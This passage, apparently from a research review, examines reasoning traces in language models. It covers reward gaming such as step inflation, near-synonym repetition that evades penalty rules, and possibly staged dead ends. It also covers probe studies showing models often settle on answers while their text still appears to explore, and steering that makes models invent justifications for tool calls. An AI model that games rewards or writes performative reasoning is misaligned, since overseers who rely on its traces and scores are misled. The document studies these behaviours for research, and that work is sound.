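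The penalty overrides the other rewards. In a successful run, an action earns 1.5 if the conditions for its stage are met and 0.5 if they aren't. In a failed run, it earns −0.8 or −1.2, respectively. If the programs flag an action, its reward drops to −1 unless it was already lower. The reward for a repeated test in an otherwise perfect run therefore drops from 1.5 to −1.

Wang and colleagues use these extra rewards only when every attempt in a group fails or at least 75% succeed, because outcome rewards give a less stable signal in those cases. A misled judge would do the most damage when every attempt in a group succeeds, so some safeguard is necessary.

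A penalty-only reward can penalize only the behavior its rules describe. An agent might evade those rules by changing a comment between two runs of a test, or by calling the same test by another name. Cheng and colleagues met this problem in a separate run, where correct but highly repetitive responses set off a collapse within five updates. They tried withholding the reward when a program detected repeated text, but the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program missed.

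### Three lines of thinking

Some rewards for how a trace looks don't lead to obvious padding. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions and used each one to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Every run also included three fixed rewards for formatting and correct answers.

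The best single addition gave 3 points for at least three non-empty lines of thinking, 2 points for two lines and 1 point for one. The content of the lines didn't affect the score, so a model could have earned all 3 points with three lines of filler. That was as large as the reward for an exactly right answer.

Yet accuracy was 64.9% with this reward, compared with 43.8% for the three fixed rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues then audited the reward for hacking. The trained model wrote 6.13 lines of thinking on average, about twice as many as it needed for full marks. Correct responses averaged 6.47 lines and contained arithmetic more often than incorrect ones, which averaged 5.51 lines. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that empty padding would have produced similar line counts in both groups, or more lines in the incorrect one. They conclude that the evidence doesn't support the simplest form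 of line padding.

That is fair, and the result is a useful warning against assuming that a model will abuse a reward just because it could. But three features of the experiment limit what it shows about staged exploration.

- The reward stops at three lines, so a fourth line earns nothing. If all the attempts in a group already exceed three, they get the same 3 points, which cancel out when GRPO compares them.
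- The audit compares right answers with wrong ones from a trained model. It doesn't compare the model with itself before training, or with one trained without the reward.
- A line of text isn't a line of inquiry. Six lines of working on a single method would score as well as three different attempts.

Some of the accuracy gain may also come from formatting, because the scoring counts a right answer outside the required tags as wrong.

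The cap on the bonus may be the most useful lesson here. If most traces already earn the full bonus without gaming, a model gains little by adding more of the rewarded behavior. Dead ends are harder to cap, since a genuine trace can contain none on an easy question and many on a hard one.

The same search also showed that penalties can wreck training. Three of the 50 rewards did so, including one meant to control the length of the thinking and another meant to keep the answer out of it. These three runs scored between 0.06 and 0.17 on F1, a measure combining right answers with usable formatting, compared with 0.61 for the fixed rewards alone. Ahmadi and colleagues blame large penalties that applied regardless of correctness and dominated training before the model had found anything that worked. A model can't earn extra points from a penalty-only reward, but a penalty that is too harsh can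 outweigh the reward for solving the problem.

### From counted steps to dead ends

The experiments by Cheng and Rahman come closest to the test that would establish gaming, because they trained the same model under different rewards and saw its writing change. They found that a model can learn to plan without solving, or to multiply its steps, because those habits earn reward. The only evidence of staged errors is a brief report by Abbasloo and Cheng, and there is only a plausible warning that ritual retesting could occur.

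None of these experiments rewarded a model specifically for abandoned hypotheses or second thoughts. The claim that models would stage them for reward is therefore an inference, though a fairly strong one. The mechanism doesn't require the rewarded text to be a calculation step, and inventing an idea to reject is no harder than splitting a calculation into two steps. The main reason for doubt is that exploration written for reward might sometimes be useful, since a model that raises an alternative only to earn reward could still notice that the alternative is right.

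Comparing training runs with and without a bonus for dead ends would settle whether the bonus leads models to stage them, but researchers would have to count the dead ends that contributed nothing to the answer, which is difficult. Rahman and colleagues could detect step inflation by counting steps, and falling benchmark scores revealed the gaming in Cheng's model. A staged dead end in a trace that reaches the right answer leaves neither sign, so researchers have to find out whether the passage contributed to the answer.

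## Do reconsiderations in reasoning traces change the answer?

Once a model has proposed an answer, its later reconsiderations seldom change it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* by listing every proposed answer in a trace, in order, and looking for changes. They examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics problems.

### Counting changed answers

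A separate language model read each trace line by line and listed the candidate answers. A line counted if it gave what the question asked for or left only a trivial last step, such as adding two known numbers. The model didn't need to solve the problem itself. Human annotators checked 426 of its extractions and accepted 94%.

Kang and colleagues call the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, so the label doesn't mean that the model verified anything. A reflection is corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most cases under 2% were corrective.

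The paper reports that text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (word fragments that models read and write), depending on the model, though the token counts in its appendix give a range of about 15% to 41%. With this additional text, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The counting method inflates the 90% because the reader had instructions to record every restatement. For example, "m + n = 38" followed by "So the answer is 38" counts as a confirmatory reflection, although the model reconsidered nothing. The method also leaves out whatever the model tries and drops before it has any answer, which includes many dead ends.

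A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model explored. The answer changes from 12 to 13 in the honest fence trace and from 300 to 13 in the staged one, and both changes count as corrective reflections.

### How many wrong answers were there to correct?

Most first answers were already right, so a fairer measure of reflection is the share of wrong first answers it corrected. Qwen3-8B's first answers were right 81.2% of the time on average and its final answers 84.7%, so reflection corrected 3.5 of the 18.8 percentage points that were wrong, or nearly a fifth. Across the eight models, the share ranges from about 7% to 19%. These are net figures, since models also replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

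The averages don't show the large difference between hard and easy problems. The table gives the percentage of right answers on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, an easier set.

| Model | AIME 2024, first answer | AIME 2024, final answer | MATH-500, first answer | MATH-500, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 72.5 | 72.5 | 93.1 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3 | 52.1 | 85.2 | 90.8 |
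| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.5 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7 | 82.1 | 92.2 | 97.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76.2 | 77.9 | 92.3 | 94.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4 | 78.5 | 90.9 | 93.9 |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 83.8 | 84.2 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 95.2 | 98.4 |

On AIME 2024, reflection corrected at most 9% of the wrong first answers, and one model ended up slightly worse. On MATH-500, which is easier, it corrected between about 30% and 67%. Wrong answers to easy problems are often slips that a model can catch by rechecking, but a model that fails a hard problem may be missing an idea that rechecking won't supply.

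Some of those repairs may be extraction errors. If the reader mistakes an intermediate value for the first answer, the right answer that follows looks like a correction. Five of the eight models gave wrong first answers less than 8% of the time on MATH-500, so a few such mistakes would matter.

Kang and colleagues also report that models reflect more on easier problems, and conclude that reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. Six of the eight models did propose more candidate answers per trace on easier problems. Qwen3-8B, for example, proposed 6.9 on MATH-500 and 4.3 on the harder AIME 2024. But all eight models wrote fewer tokens of reflection on MATH-500. For those six, reflections on the easier problems were therefore more numerous but shorter, and some may have only restated an earlier answer.

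In a further experiment, the researchers removed the reflections by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. Its traces became 29.9% shorter and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, which is about a quarter more wrong answers. Although most single reflections had no effect, together they raised accuracy by several points. The researchers then added a classifier that read each question and decided whether to stop at the first candidate or allow up to three. With it, the model used 24.5% fewer tokens than when it ran uninterrupted, and its accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

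### Changes of strategy

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for a bigger change than rechecking an answer, in which the model drops its approach partway through a trace and takes up another. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on mathematics with GRPO, and also trained the smallest Qwen model on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. They then used GPT-4o to label over a million traces from different stages of training.

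Only 6.31% of the traces contained such a shift, and shifts did not become more frequent or more helpful as training went on. With the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift reached the right answer, compared with 16.44% of those without one.

That comparison mostly reflects which puzzles the model was attempting. By the paper's rates, about 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, where the model solved almost nothing whether it shifted or not. On mathematics alone, the model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% without, and that gap shrank from 18 points to about 8 when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem. On crosswords, traces with a shift were right more often (20.1% against 9.6%), but the advantage was not statistically reliable when they compared attempts at the same clue.

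The remaining gap in mathematics doesn't show that shifting does harm. A model is more likely to change its plan when the plan is failing, so shifts will cluster in attempts that were already going badly. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro describe these shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning, which fits the data better than treating them as moments of insight.

The paper also tested DeepSeek-R1, but those results deserve little weight. The shift rate is at most 0.25% in the text but 4.96% in one table. In the same table, R1 solves only 54% of MATH-500 without a shift, whereas a later version of R1 reached 98.4% in tests by Kang and colleagues. The prompts also invited the models to reconsider, so even the few shifts that occurred were not wholly spontaneous. Both papers tested only models from before 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

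In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. A judge model checked each response for backtracking or verification. The paper concludes that these "aha moments" bring no gain, but its results are mixed. For three of the five models, accuracy on responses with an aha moment was higher than the model's best overall accuracy on GeoQA, a set of geometry questions (65.5% against 62.1% for the strongest model). For the other two, it was lower. The paper doesn't name the dataset used for the aha-moment figures, so the comparison is uncertain.

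Its evidence on checking is stronger. The researchers had each model write several answers, then either took the most common one or asked the model to pick the best. Voting was nearly always more accurate. One model, VLAA-Thinker-3B, scored 46.4% on GeoQA by voting among four answers and 27.5% by picking one itself. When it picked without seeing the image, its score rose slightly, to 31.6%. A check is useful only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, and a model that judges geometry better without seeing the figure is unlikely to do that.

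### Taking the words away

If writing "wait" doesn't help a model, the model should do about as well without it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method called NoWait, which makes it nearly impossible for the model to write a list of words that often open a reconsideration, including "wait", "alternatively", "hmm", "but" and "check".

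Three large models trained by reinforcement learning wrote 13% to 31% fewer tokens on three competition sets. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons, by up to 6 points, and fell in four, by up to about 2 points. Small changes mean little here because AIME has 30 problems a year and each model attempted them five times, so 2 points is three attempts.

Smaller models in the Qwen3 family lost over 12 points on AIME 2025 without the words. These models were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate a stronger model's output. Wang and colleagues suggest that such models depend on the wording of the traces they copied. Size could also explain the difference, since the distilled models had 4 to 14 billion parameters and the Qwen3 comparison model had 32 billion.

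NoWait removes the announcement of a reconsideration, but the model can still reconsider. In one example, Qwen3-32B still rejected a false root and checked its solution in both equations, in fewer words than the original trace, which had derived essentially the same algebra five times. Prompting models to skip their reasoning hurt accuracy far more. QwQ-32B fell from 73.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2024, although it also had a smaller token budget in that test. So models needed the working to answer accurately, but could drop much of the announcement and repetition around it.

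Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried to remove only the reflections that revisit an earlier step only to confirm it, which they call self-affirmation reflections. A language model classified the reflections and agreed with human labels 80.6% of the time.

Before each word, a model assigns a probability to every word it could write next. The probability of "wait" tended to be lower when it opened a self-affirming passage than when it opened another kind of reflection. When restarted just before a self-affirming "wait", the model sometimes continued the solution instead. The researchers therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability fell below a threshold.

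With the best threshold for each of five models, output became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of normal. These results look slightly better than they should because the thresholds were chosen after seeing them. At the highest threshold, which also blocks fairly confident uses of "wait", each model lost about 1 point of accuracy, and at most 1.1. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline at high thresholds to the loss of necessary reflections. This suggests that a hesitant "wait" is more dispensable than a confident one, although the losses are small and the smallest model's accuracy didn't fall steadily as the threshold rose.

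### Making a model think again

Adding a reconsideration can help more than removing one hurts. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) appended "Wait" when a fine-tuned model was about to stop. This forced the model to keep reasoning and improved its performance. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked why such a small prompt works, using models that had no special training in reasoning.

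Tsui planted the same error in two places. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. In one condition the 3 appears in the user's message, and the model usually objects. In the other it appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model often lets it stand. The "blind spot" measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

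A model that recovers from 60% of errors attributed to the user and 15% of those attributed to itself has a blind spot of 1 − 0.15/0.60, or 75%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%. The models could correct the same errors when they were attributed to the user, so they had the necessary knowledge but weren't using it.

Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of planted errors. Appending "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on.

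Every question behind these numbers contained an error, so doubt was always justified. Tsui also tested errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui presented these errors as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could have caught at least that share in their own output, but this minimum is much lower than the results on planted errors suggest.

Another experiment by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro shows that reconsidering can also turn right answers wrong. They let the small Qwen model answer each question, then ran it again with an added line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. On crosswords, gains and losses nearly balanced. The gains were larger when the model had been unsure of its wording on the first pass.

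These results are consistent with long traces containing many reflections that don't change the answer. Extra reconsideration helps most when a model has barely checked its work, and by the sixth check of a MATH-500 answer, there is usually nothing left to find. The reasoning models in Tsui's tests had little or no blind spot because they already recheck their work unprompted.

### Where the habit comes from

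DeepSeek-R1-Zero began writing "wait" more often during training, although it was never directly rewarded for doing so. One explanation is that the model had the habit before reinforcement learning began. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found self-reflection in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been rewarded for right answers.

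Models also learn the habit by imitating each other. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "hmm" in fine-tuning datasets. The typical example had none in five ordinary instruction datasets. In two large collections of traces from reasoning models, it had 30 in one and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning a Llama model on just 5,306 traces from one of these collections, with no reward for reconsidering, cut its blind spot by 76%. The improvement appeared on mathematical errors, even though over 98% of the traces were not about mathematics.

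Reinforcement learning then acts on an existing habit. In the group of 16 attempts rewarded only for their answers, training gives an idle "wait" a push of +1.73 in each of the 4 right attempts and −0.58 in each of the 12 wrong ones. If the word appears in half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones, the pushes are 2 × 1.73 and 6 × −0.58, which cancel, so training doesn't discourage it. If it appears in 3 of the 4 right attempts and still in half of the wrong ones, the total is about +1.7 and the word becomes more common, even if it did nothing to produce the right answers.

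The usual GRPO formula, which Wu and colleagues write out in full, also divides each attempt's contribution to the training update by the attempt's length. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is therefore penalised half as much per token as one of 1,000, which favours longer wrong answers. Right answers are reinforced less per token as they get longer, so the formula favours shorter right answers.

Even rewarding brevity doesn't eliminate the habit. Liu and colleagues examined models trained to prefer shorter correct answers. One mildly compressed model gave longer answers than before on 6% of questions, and when they inspected such cases by hand, they found that self-affirming passages were often the reason.

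Even so, exploratory habits in the text seem to help a model improve during reinforcement learning. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) prepared a model for reinforcement learning with worked solutions that displayed behaviours such as backtracking and verification. Solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, provided they showed those behaviours.

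Kang and colleagues found a different kind of benefit. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and cut them after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, making six training sets with increasing amounts of reflection. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the one with the most reflection covered 3,405 questions and the one with the least covered 6,754. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each set.

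Training on the most reflective set of Qwen3-8B traces gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3, although the trained models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per trace. With DeepSeek-R1 traces, the total gain was 3.8 points, of which 2.65 came from first answers. The researchers suggest that a trace with several reconsiderations shows the model several ways to solve the same problem, which teaches it to get new problems right at the first attempt more often.

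If so, a reconsideration can be useful in training data even if it doesn't change the answer in the traces of the model trained on it. In another comparison, Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. Accuracy hardly changed, and models trained on more corrections were no better at turning a wrong answer into a right one.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two models that the researchers compared before and after training. It improved first answers by 7.7 points on the smaller model and 4.6 on the larger, but increased the contribution of later reflections by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively.

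### Habit or gaming?

Most of this text is habit rather than gaming, because training didn't reward it. But the model already produces ritual reconsiderations in bulk, so if a developer adds a bonus for reconsidering, a judge that credits second looks will reward them from the first training step. The model can then earn more reward just by writing more of them. A high count of "wait" after the bonus is added would prove little unless the developer knew the count before.

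Changed answers offer a better comparison. If a bonus triples the number of reconsiderations but the model still corrects the same share of its wrong first answers, the extra reconsiderations are probably padding. If corrections become more common but first answers get worse, the model may be staging errors. Neither sign would reveal a dead end that the model stages before it proposes any answer, and a reconsideration that doesn't change the answer may still have been a real check. To distinguish those cases, researchers need to know whether the answer was still undecided when the model wrote the passage, which they can estimate by probing its internal activations.

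## Has the model settled on its answer while it still appears to explore?

On questions that mostly test recall, the model has often settled on its answer while it still appears to explore. On harder questions, the answer tends to develop along with the text. Researchers check this by estimating, partway through a trace, which answer the model will give. An accurate early estimate doesn't prove that the rest of the trace was for show, because the answer can be predictable before the model has decided on it.

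### Three ways to read an unfinished trace

Suppose the fence question comes with four choices: A for 11 posts, B for 12, C for 13 and D for 300. The model has just ruled out 12 and hasn't yet proposed another answer.

A probe estimates the answer a model will give from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. To train a probe, researchers record activations from many traces, cut the recordings at random points, and teach a small classifier to predict the answer the model eventually gave. Partway through a new trace, the probe might assign answer C a probability of 85%, without interrupting the model's writing.

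In forced answering, researchers cut the trace short, add text that closes the reasoning and opens the answer, and look at the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. This method uses the model's own answering process, but the abrupt stop is unlike anything in the model's normal writing and may distort the result.

A text-only monitor is a second language model that is given the question and the text written so far. It predicts which answer the first model will give, or abstains if the text gives no sign. Here the text rules out B but gives the monitor little reason to pick C.

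If the probe and the forced answer both give C while the monitor abstains, the model has an answer available that its text doesn't yet show. Boppana and colleagues treat this gap as the sign of performative reasoning.

### Recall questions and graduate science

They measured the gap on traces from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as the monitor.

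A probe that looked at one token at a time predicted R1's answers on MMLU-Redux with 31.9% accuracy, averaged over the whole trace, while a probe that could weigh all the tokens so far reached 88.0%. The same design trained on random labels got 28.2%, about chance, which suggests that the successful probe was detecting an answer already present in the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

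The "performativity rate" compares how fast accuracy rises as the trace goes on. If the probe's accuracy climbs from 0.90 to 0.98 while the monitor's climbs from 0.45 to 0.95, the probe gains 0.08, the monitor gains 0.50, and the rate is about 0.42. (The paper smooths the curves and averages the difference in slope over twenty stretches of the trace.) A rate near zero means that both improve together. These are the rates:

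| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1 differs sharply between easy and hard questions, but the rate for GPT-OSS falls only by about half on hard questions, so a fair amount of its reasoning there looks performative too.

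The rate can be zero even when the probe is well ahead throughout, as when the probe goes from 0.5 to 0.9 while the monitor goes from 0.1 to 0.5. The monitor was also instructed to abstain rather than guess too early, so part of the gap on easy questions may come from that caution. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where they averaged 67.8% for R1 and only 50.7% for GPT-OSS. But that transfer can't explain the main contrast, because forced answering needs no training and gives nearly the same result.

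R1 was asked a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe put over 90% probability on one choice before the trace began, and its confidence didn't change while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

Larger models appear to settle earlier on the same questions. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test on four smaller models trained on R1's output. Averaged over the trace, the best probe's accuracy was 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, 64.5% at 7 billion, 71.8% at 14 billion and 73.4% at 32 billion, compared with 88.0% for R1. On the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. The natural explanation is that small models have to work out answers that large models can recall from memory. But probe training seems to have been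 unstable for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, so the probes may account for some of the difference.

If the answer is available early, a developer can save money by stopping there. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved 50% of the tokens, again with 97% kept. (The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% and 30% "with similar accuracy".)

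The text that looked unnecessary was preventing some mistakes, since without it the model kept only 97% of its performance. For a model that is right on 90% of questions, that means falling to about 87.3%, or about a quarter more wrong answers.

### Second thoughts under steady confidence

A reconsideration would look especially staged if the model had been sure of its answer throughout. The abstract of the Boppana paper reports that backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts substantially, and interprets them as signs of real uncertainty. The paper's detailed results are weaker than the abstract suggests.

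In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout. The monitor marked 0.020 changes of course per step in these traces, compared with 0.045 in the rest. On average, that is one change in a steadily confident trace of 50 steps and a little over two in a less confident trace of the same length. GPT-OSS showed a similar ratio, with 0.053 changes per step in steadily confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

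The difference is real, but far from "almost exclusively". These figures and the overall rates in the paper's appendix imply that about 15% of R1's marked changes of course, and about 10% of GPT-OSS's, came in traces where the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. The remaining traces did not all contain large shifts either, since they would include any trace that began at 85% and rose smoothly to 99%.

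So the result supports the claim that models reconsider more on questions that leave them unsure, but it doesn't show that a particular reconsideration coincides with a change of mind.

The paper tested that separately by checking whether reconsiderations cluster around shifts in the probe's reading. The researchers counted a shift when the leading answer's probability changed by at least 20 percentage points from one step to the next, then looked for reconsiderations in the following ten steps. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts and in 35% of stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond, the pattern disappeared for R1 and reversed for GPT-OSS.

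The results changed substantially with window length and threshold, and Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent relationship at this scale. When a shift comes before the written reconsideration, the model may be reporting a change that has already happened, but writing the reconsideration may have helped cause the change if it came first. These data are not enough to tell which is more common.

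### When does an answer count as settled?

Different papers draw the line in different places. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses forced answering and defines the commitment point as

c = min{t : F(x, y₁…y_t) = a*}

Here x is the question, y₁ to y_t are the first t steps of the trace, F is the answer the model gives if it must stop there, and a* is the correct answer. The paper counts every step after c as performative, because the correct answer was already available.

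Suppose that forced answers after five steps of the fence trace are 13, 12, 12, 13 and 13. By this definition the model commits at step 1, and everything after that counts as performance, even though it would have answered 12 at steps 2 and 3. A stricter rule, which requires the answer to stay right at every later step, puts commitment at step 4. This is closer to what people mean by settling, but it can only be applied in hindsight because it depends on the later answers.

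Both rules look for the correct answer, so a trace that settles early on a wrong one has no commitment point. *Drop the Act* also warns that the timing of commitment is unrelated to validity, since a valid proof can end in a long restatement and a short invalid proof may contain no idle text.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each reasoning step. They found that traces typically move through temporary guesses, then switch to a stable, confident answer well before the end, often within a single step. Later steps don't change that answer's probability. Stopping at the switch shortened traces by up to 55% with little effect on performance. This is good evidence that the pattern is common, because the study checked whether the answer stayed stable, not just when it first appeared.

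### Agreement on 61.9% of steps

Li and colleagues ran the broadest survey, covering nine open-weight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks. They tested whether a model's internal answer and its written answer arrive at the same time. Suppose a five-step trace first states the answer at step 5, but the model appears to favour it from step 2. The internal and written answers disagree at steps 2, 3 and 4, so they agree at two of the five steps, or 40%. Agreement averaged 61.9% across all models and benchmarks.

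That figure depends on how Li and colleagues detected the internal and written answers. For the internal answer, they used the logit lens, which converts activations into probabilities for the next word as if the model were about to write it. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. For the written answer, they checked whether the correct answer, or a close variant, had appeared anywhere in the text so far.

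The threshold looks low, since four equally likely choices would each get 0.25, but average agreement hardly moved when the researchers varied it from 0.1 to 0.5. There are more serious problems:

- Both measures track the correct answer and not the model's own. If a model settles on a wrong answer at once and never mentions the right one, the internal and written signals are both absent at every step, which counts as perfect agreement.
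- A string can appear without being an answer. If the correct answer is 2, any 2 in the working would count, and on multiple-choice questions a model may mention the right option just by going through the list.
- The logit lens may detect that the model is about to write the answer, not that it has worked it out. In one trace, a model derived a bound of 16 while the probability stood at 0.00. The probability jumped to 1.00 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

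These problems also affect the paper's best-known finding, that 58.0% of 168,302 mismatches were "confabulated" steps, written after the model had committed to an answer. A step gets this label if the two signals disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. The rule sets no minimum probability. If the right option has appeared in a list and its probability stays at 0.05, the step qualifies, although the model hasn't committed to anything.

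This may happen often. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the written signal tended to appear before the internal one. Across all the benchmarks, the researchers estimate that about 85% of confabulated steps came from traces where the model had not locked on to the answer at least two steps before stating it. They present this as evidence that confabulation is more than a by-product of early commitment. One would also expect this result if many of the steps had nothing to do with commitment.

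Li and colleagues examined 1,704 of these steps from 314 traces to answer the objection that the steps might be real checks. The average probability of the answer was 0.851, and the preferred answer never changed. The high average is some evidence against the objection for this sample, which is less than 2% of the total. The lack of changes is much weaker evidence, because the researchers had selected steps where the probability barely moved, which excluded any check that made the model change its answer.

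At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps made up 57.6% of mismatches in Qwen2.5, an ordinary model, and 37.4% in a reasoning version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. But the number of these steps fell only slightly, from 10,096 to 9,674. The share fell mainly because other mismatches became more common, especially strong conflicts between the internal signal and the text.

### Cutting and replacing the late steps

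Two further experiments by Li and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the confabulated steps. In the first, they took 2,088 traces in which only the confabulation detector had fired, cut each one at a flagged step, and made the model answer. Accuracy after these cuts was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step in the same trace, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away.

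However, the researchers chose the confabulated step where the correct answer's probability was highest, so a good result there is not surprising. The test also compares one shortened trace with another, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would have gained by finishing.

The gain over a nearby cut varied by benchmark. It was 8.0 points on a set of logical deduction puzzles and 4.5 on MMLU-Pro, but there was no gain on MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. On PrOntoQA, a test of symbolic logic, accuracy fell by 4.5 points, though that could be chance. Li and colleagues conclude that on tasks with heavy computation, the model was still working out the answer at the step where they cut.

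The second experiment replaced a single step with text of the same length from another trace and left the rest of the trace intact. Over 1,733 cases, replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Replacing a nearby step lowered it by 2.0 points, and a random one by 2.1. This is the stronger test, because the substituted text could have misled the model and mostly didn't. But no replacement lowered accuracy much, since the rest of the trace was still there to support the answer. PrOntoQA was again an exception, with a loss of 8.8 points.

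The two experiments match the pattern in the Boppana paper, in which late text matters less on easy questions. Li and colleagues also report that traces help accuracy most where the timing agrees least, with a correlation of −0.42, which looks like the opposite pattern. That result depends on a single benchmark, a graph-planning test called ProsQA, and without it the correlation is +0.09.

### Answers before the first word

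A probe may be able to predict the answer before a trace starts, as well as partway through it. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained probes on the last token before the reasoning. On most tasks the probes scored above 0.9 AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) gives such scores for five small Gemma and Qwen models. They range from 0.988 to 1.000 for spotting anachronisms and from 0.808 to 0.961 for questions about sports. They are lower for logical deduction, from 0.688 to 0.878. That was also the task where the models did worst when they answered without a trace and gained most from writing one, which suggests they worked out those answers as they wrote.

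A probe could score high on the easy tasks without detecting a decision. If the model nearly always answers correctly, a probe that only recognizes an anachronism will still predict the model's answer. Cox and colleagues therefore used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs. Pushing along the probe's direction reversed the model's answer in over half of cases, far more often than pushing in unrelated directions did. When the push led to a wrong answer, the model sometimes invented false premises and sometimes stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

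*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on the decision whether to call a software tool. A probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets before the two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, had written a word. The AUC dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and was nearly perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one over 80% of the time.

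To steer the models, the researchers averaged the activations before cases with a tool call (μ₊) and before cases without one (μ₋), took the difference, and added it to the activations h with strength α:

v = μ₊ − μ₋, h′ = h + αv

According to the abstract, this reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. At the strongest settings, with reasoning on, the range was 11% to 79%. A direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

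The models often justified the new decision in their reasoning. When Qwen3-4B was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally replied that it couldn't. When steered towards calling a tool, it wrote that the request was about playing music, not volume, then set the volume to 100 as if that would play the song. In one test set, two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's reversals towards a tool call. In 53 of them, Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call, and in the other 5 it had mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it.

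Extra hesitation was more common when steering pushed the model away from a tool call. Of 27 such reversals that the judges agreed on, 18 showed mainly more hedging and repeated re-evaluation. So did 19 of the 46 cases in which the model resisted and called the tool anyway. These traces look more exploratory than the originals, but the steering caused the extra second thoughts, not anything new in the problem. A judge that rewards reconsideration would have rewarded them.

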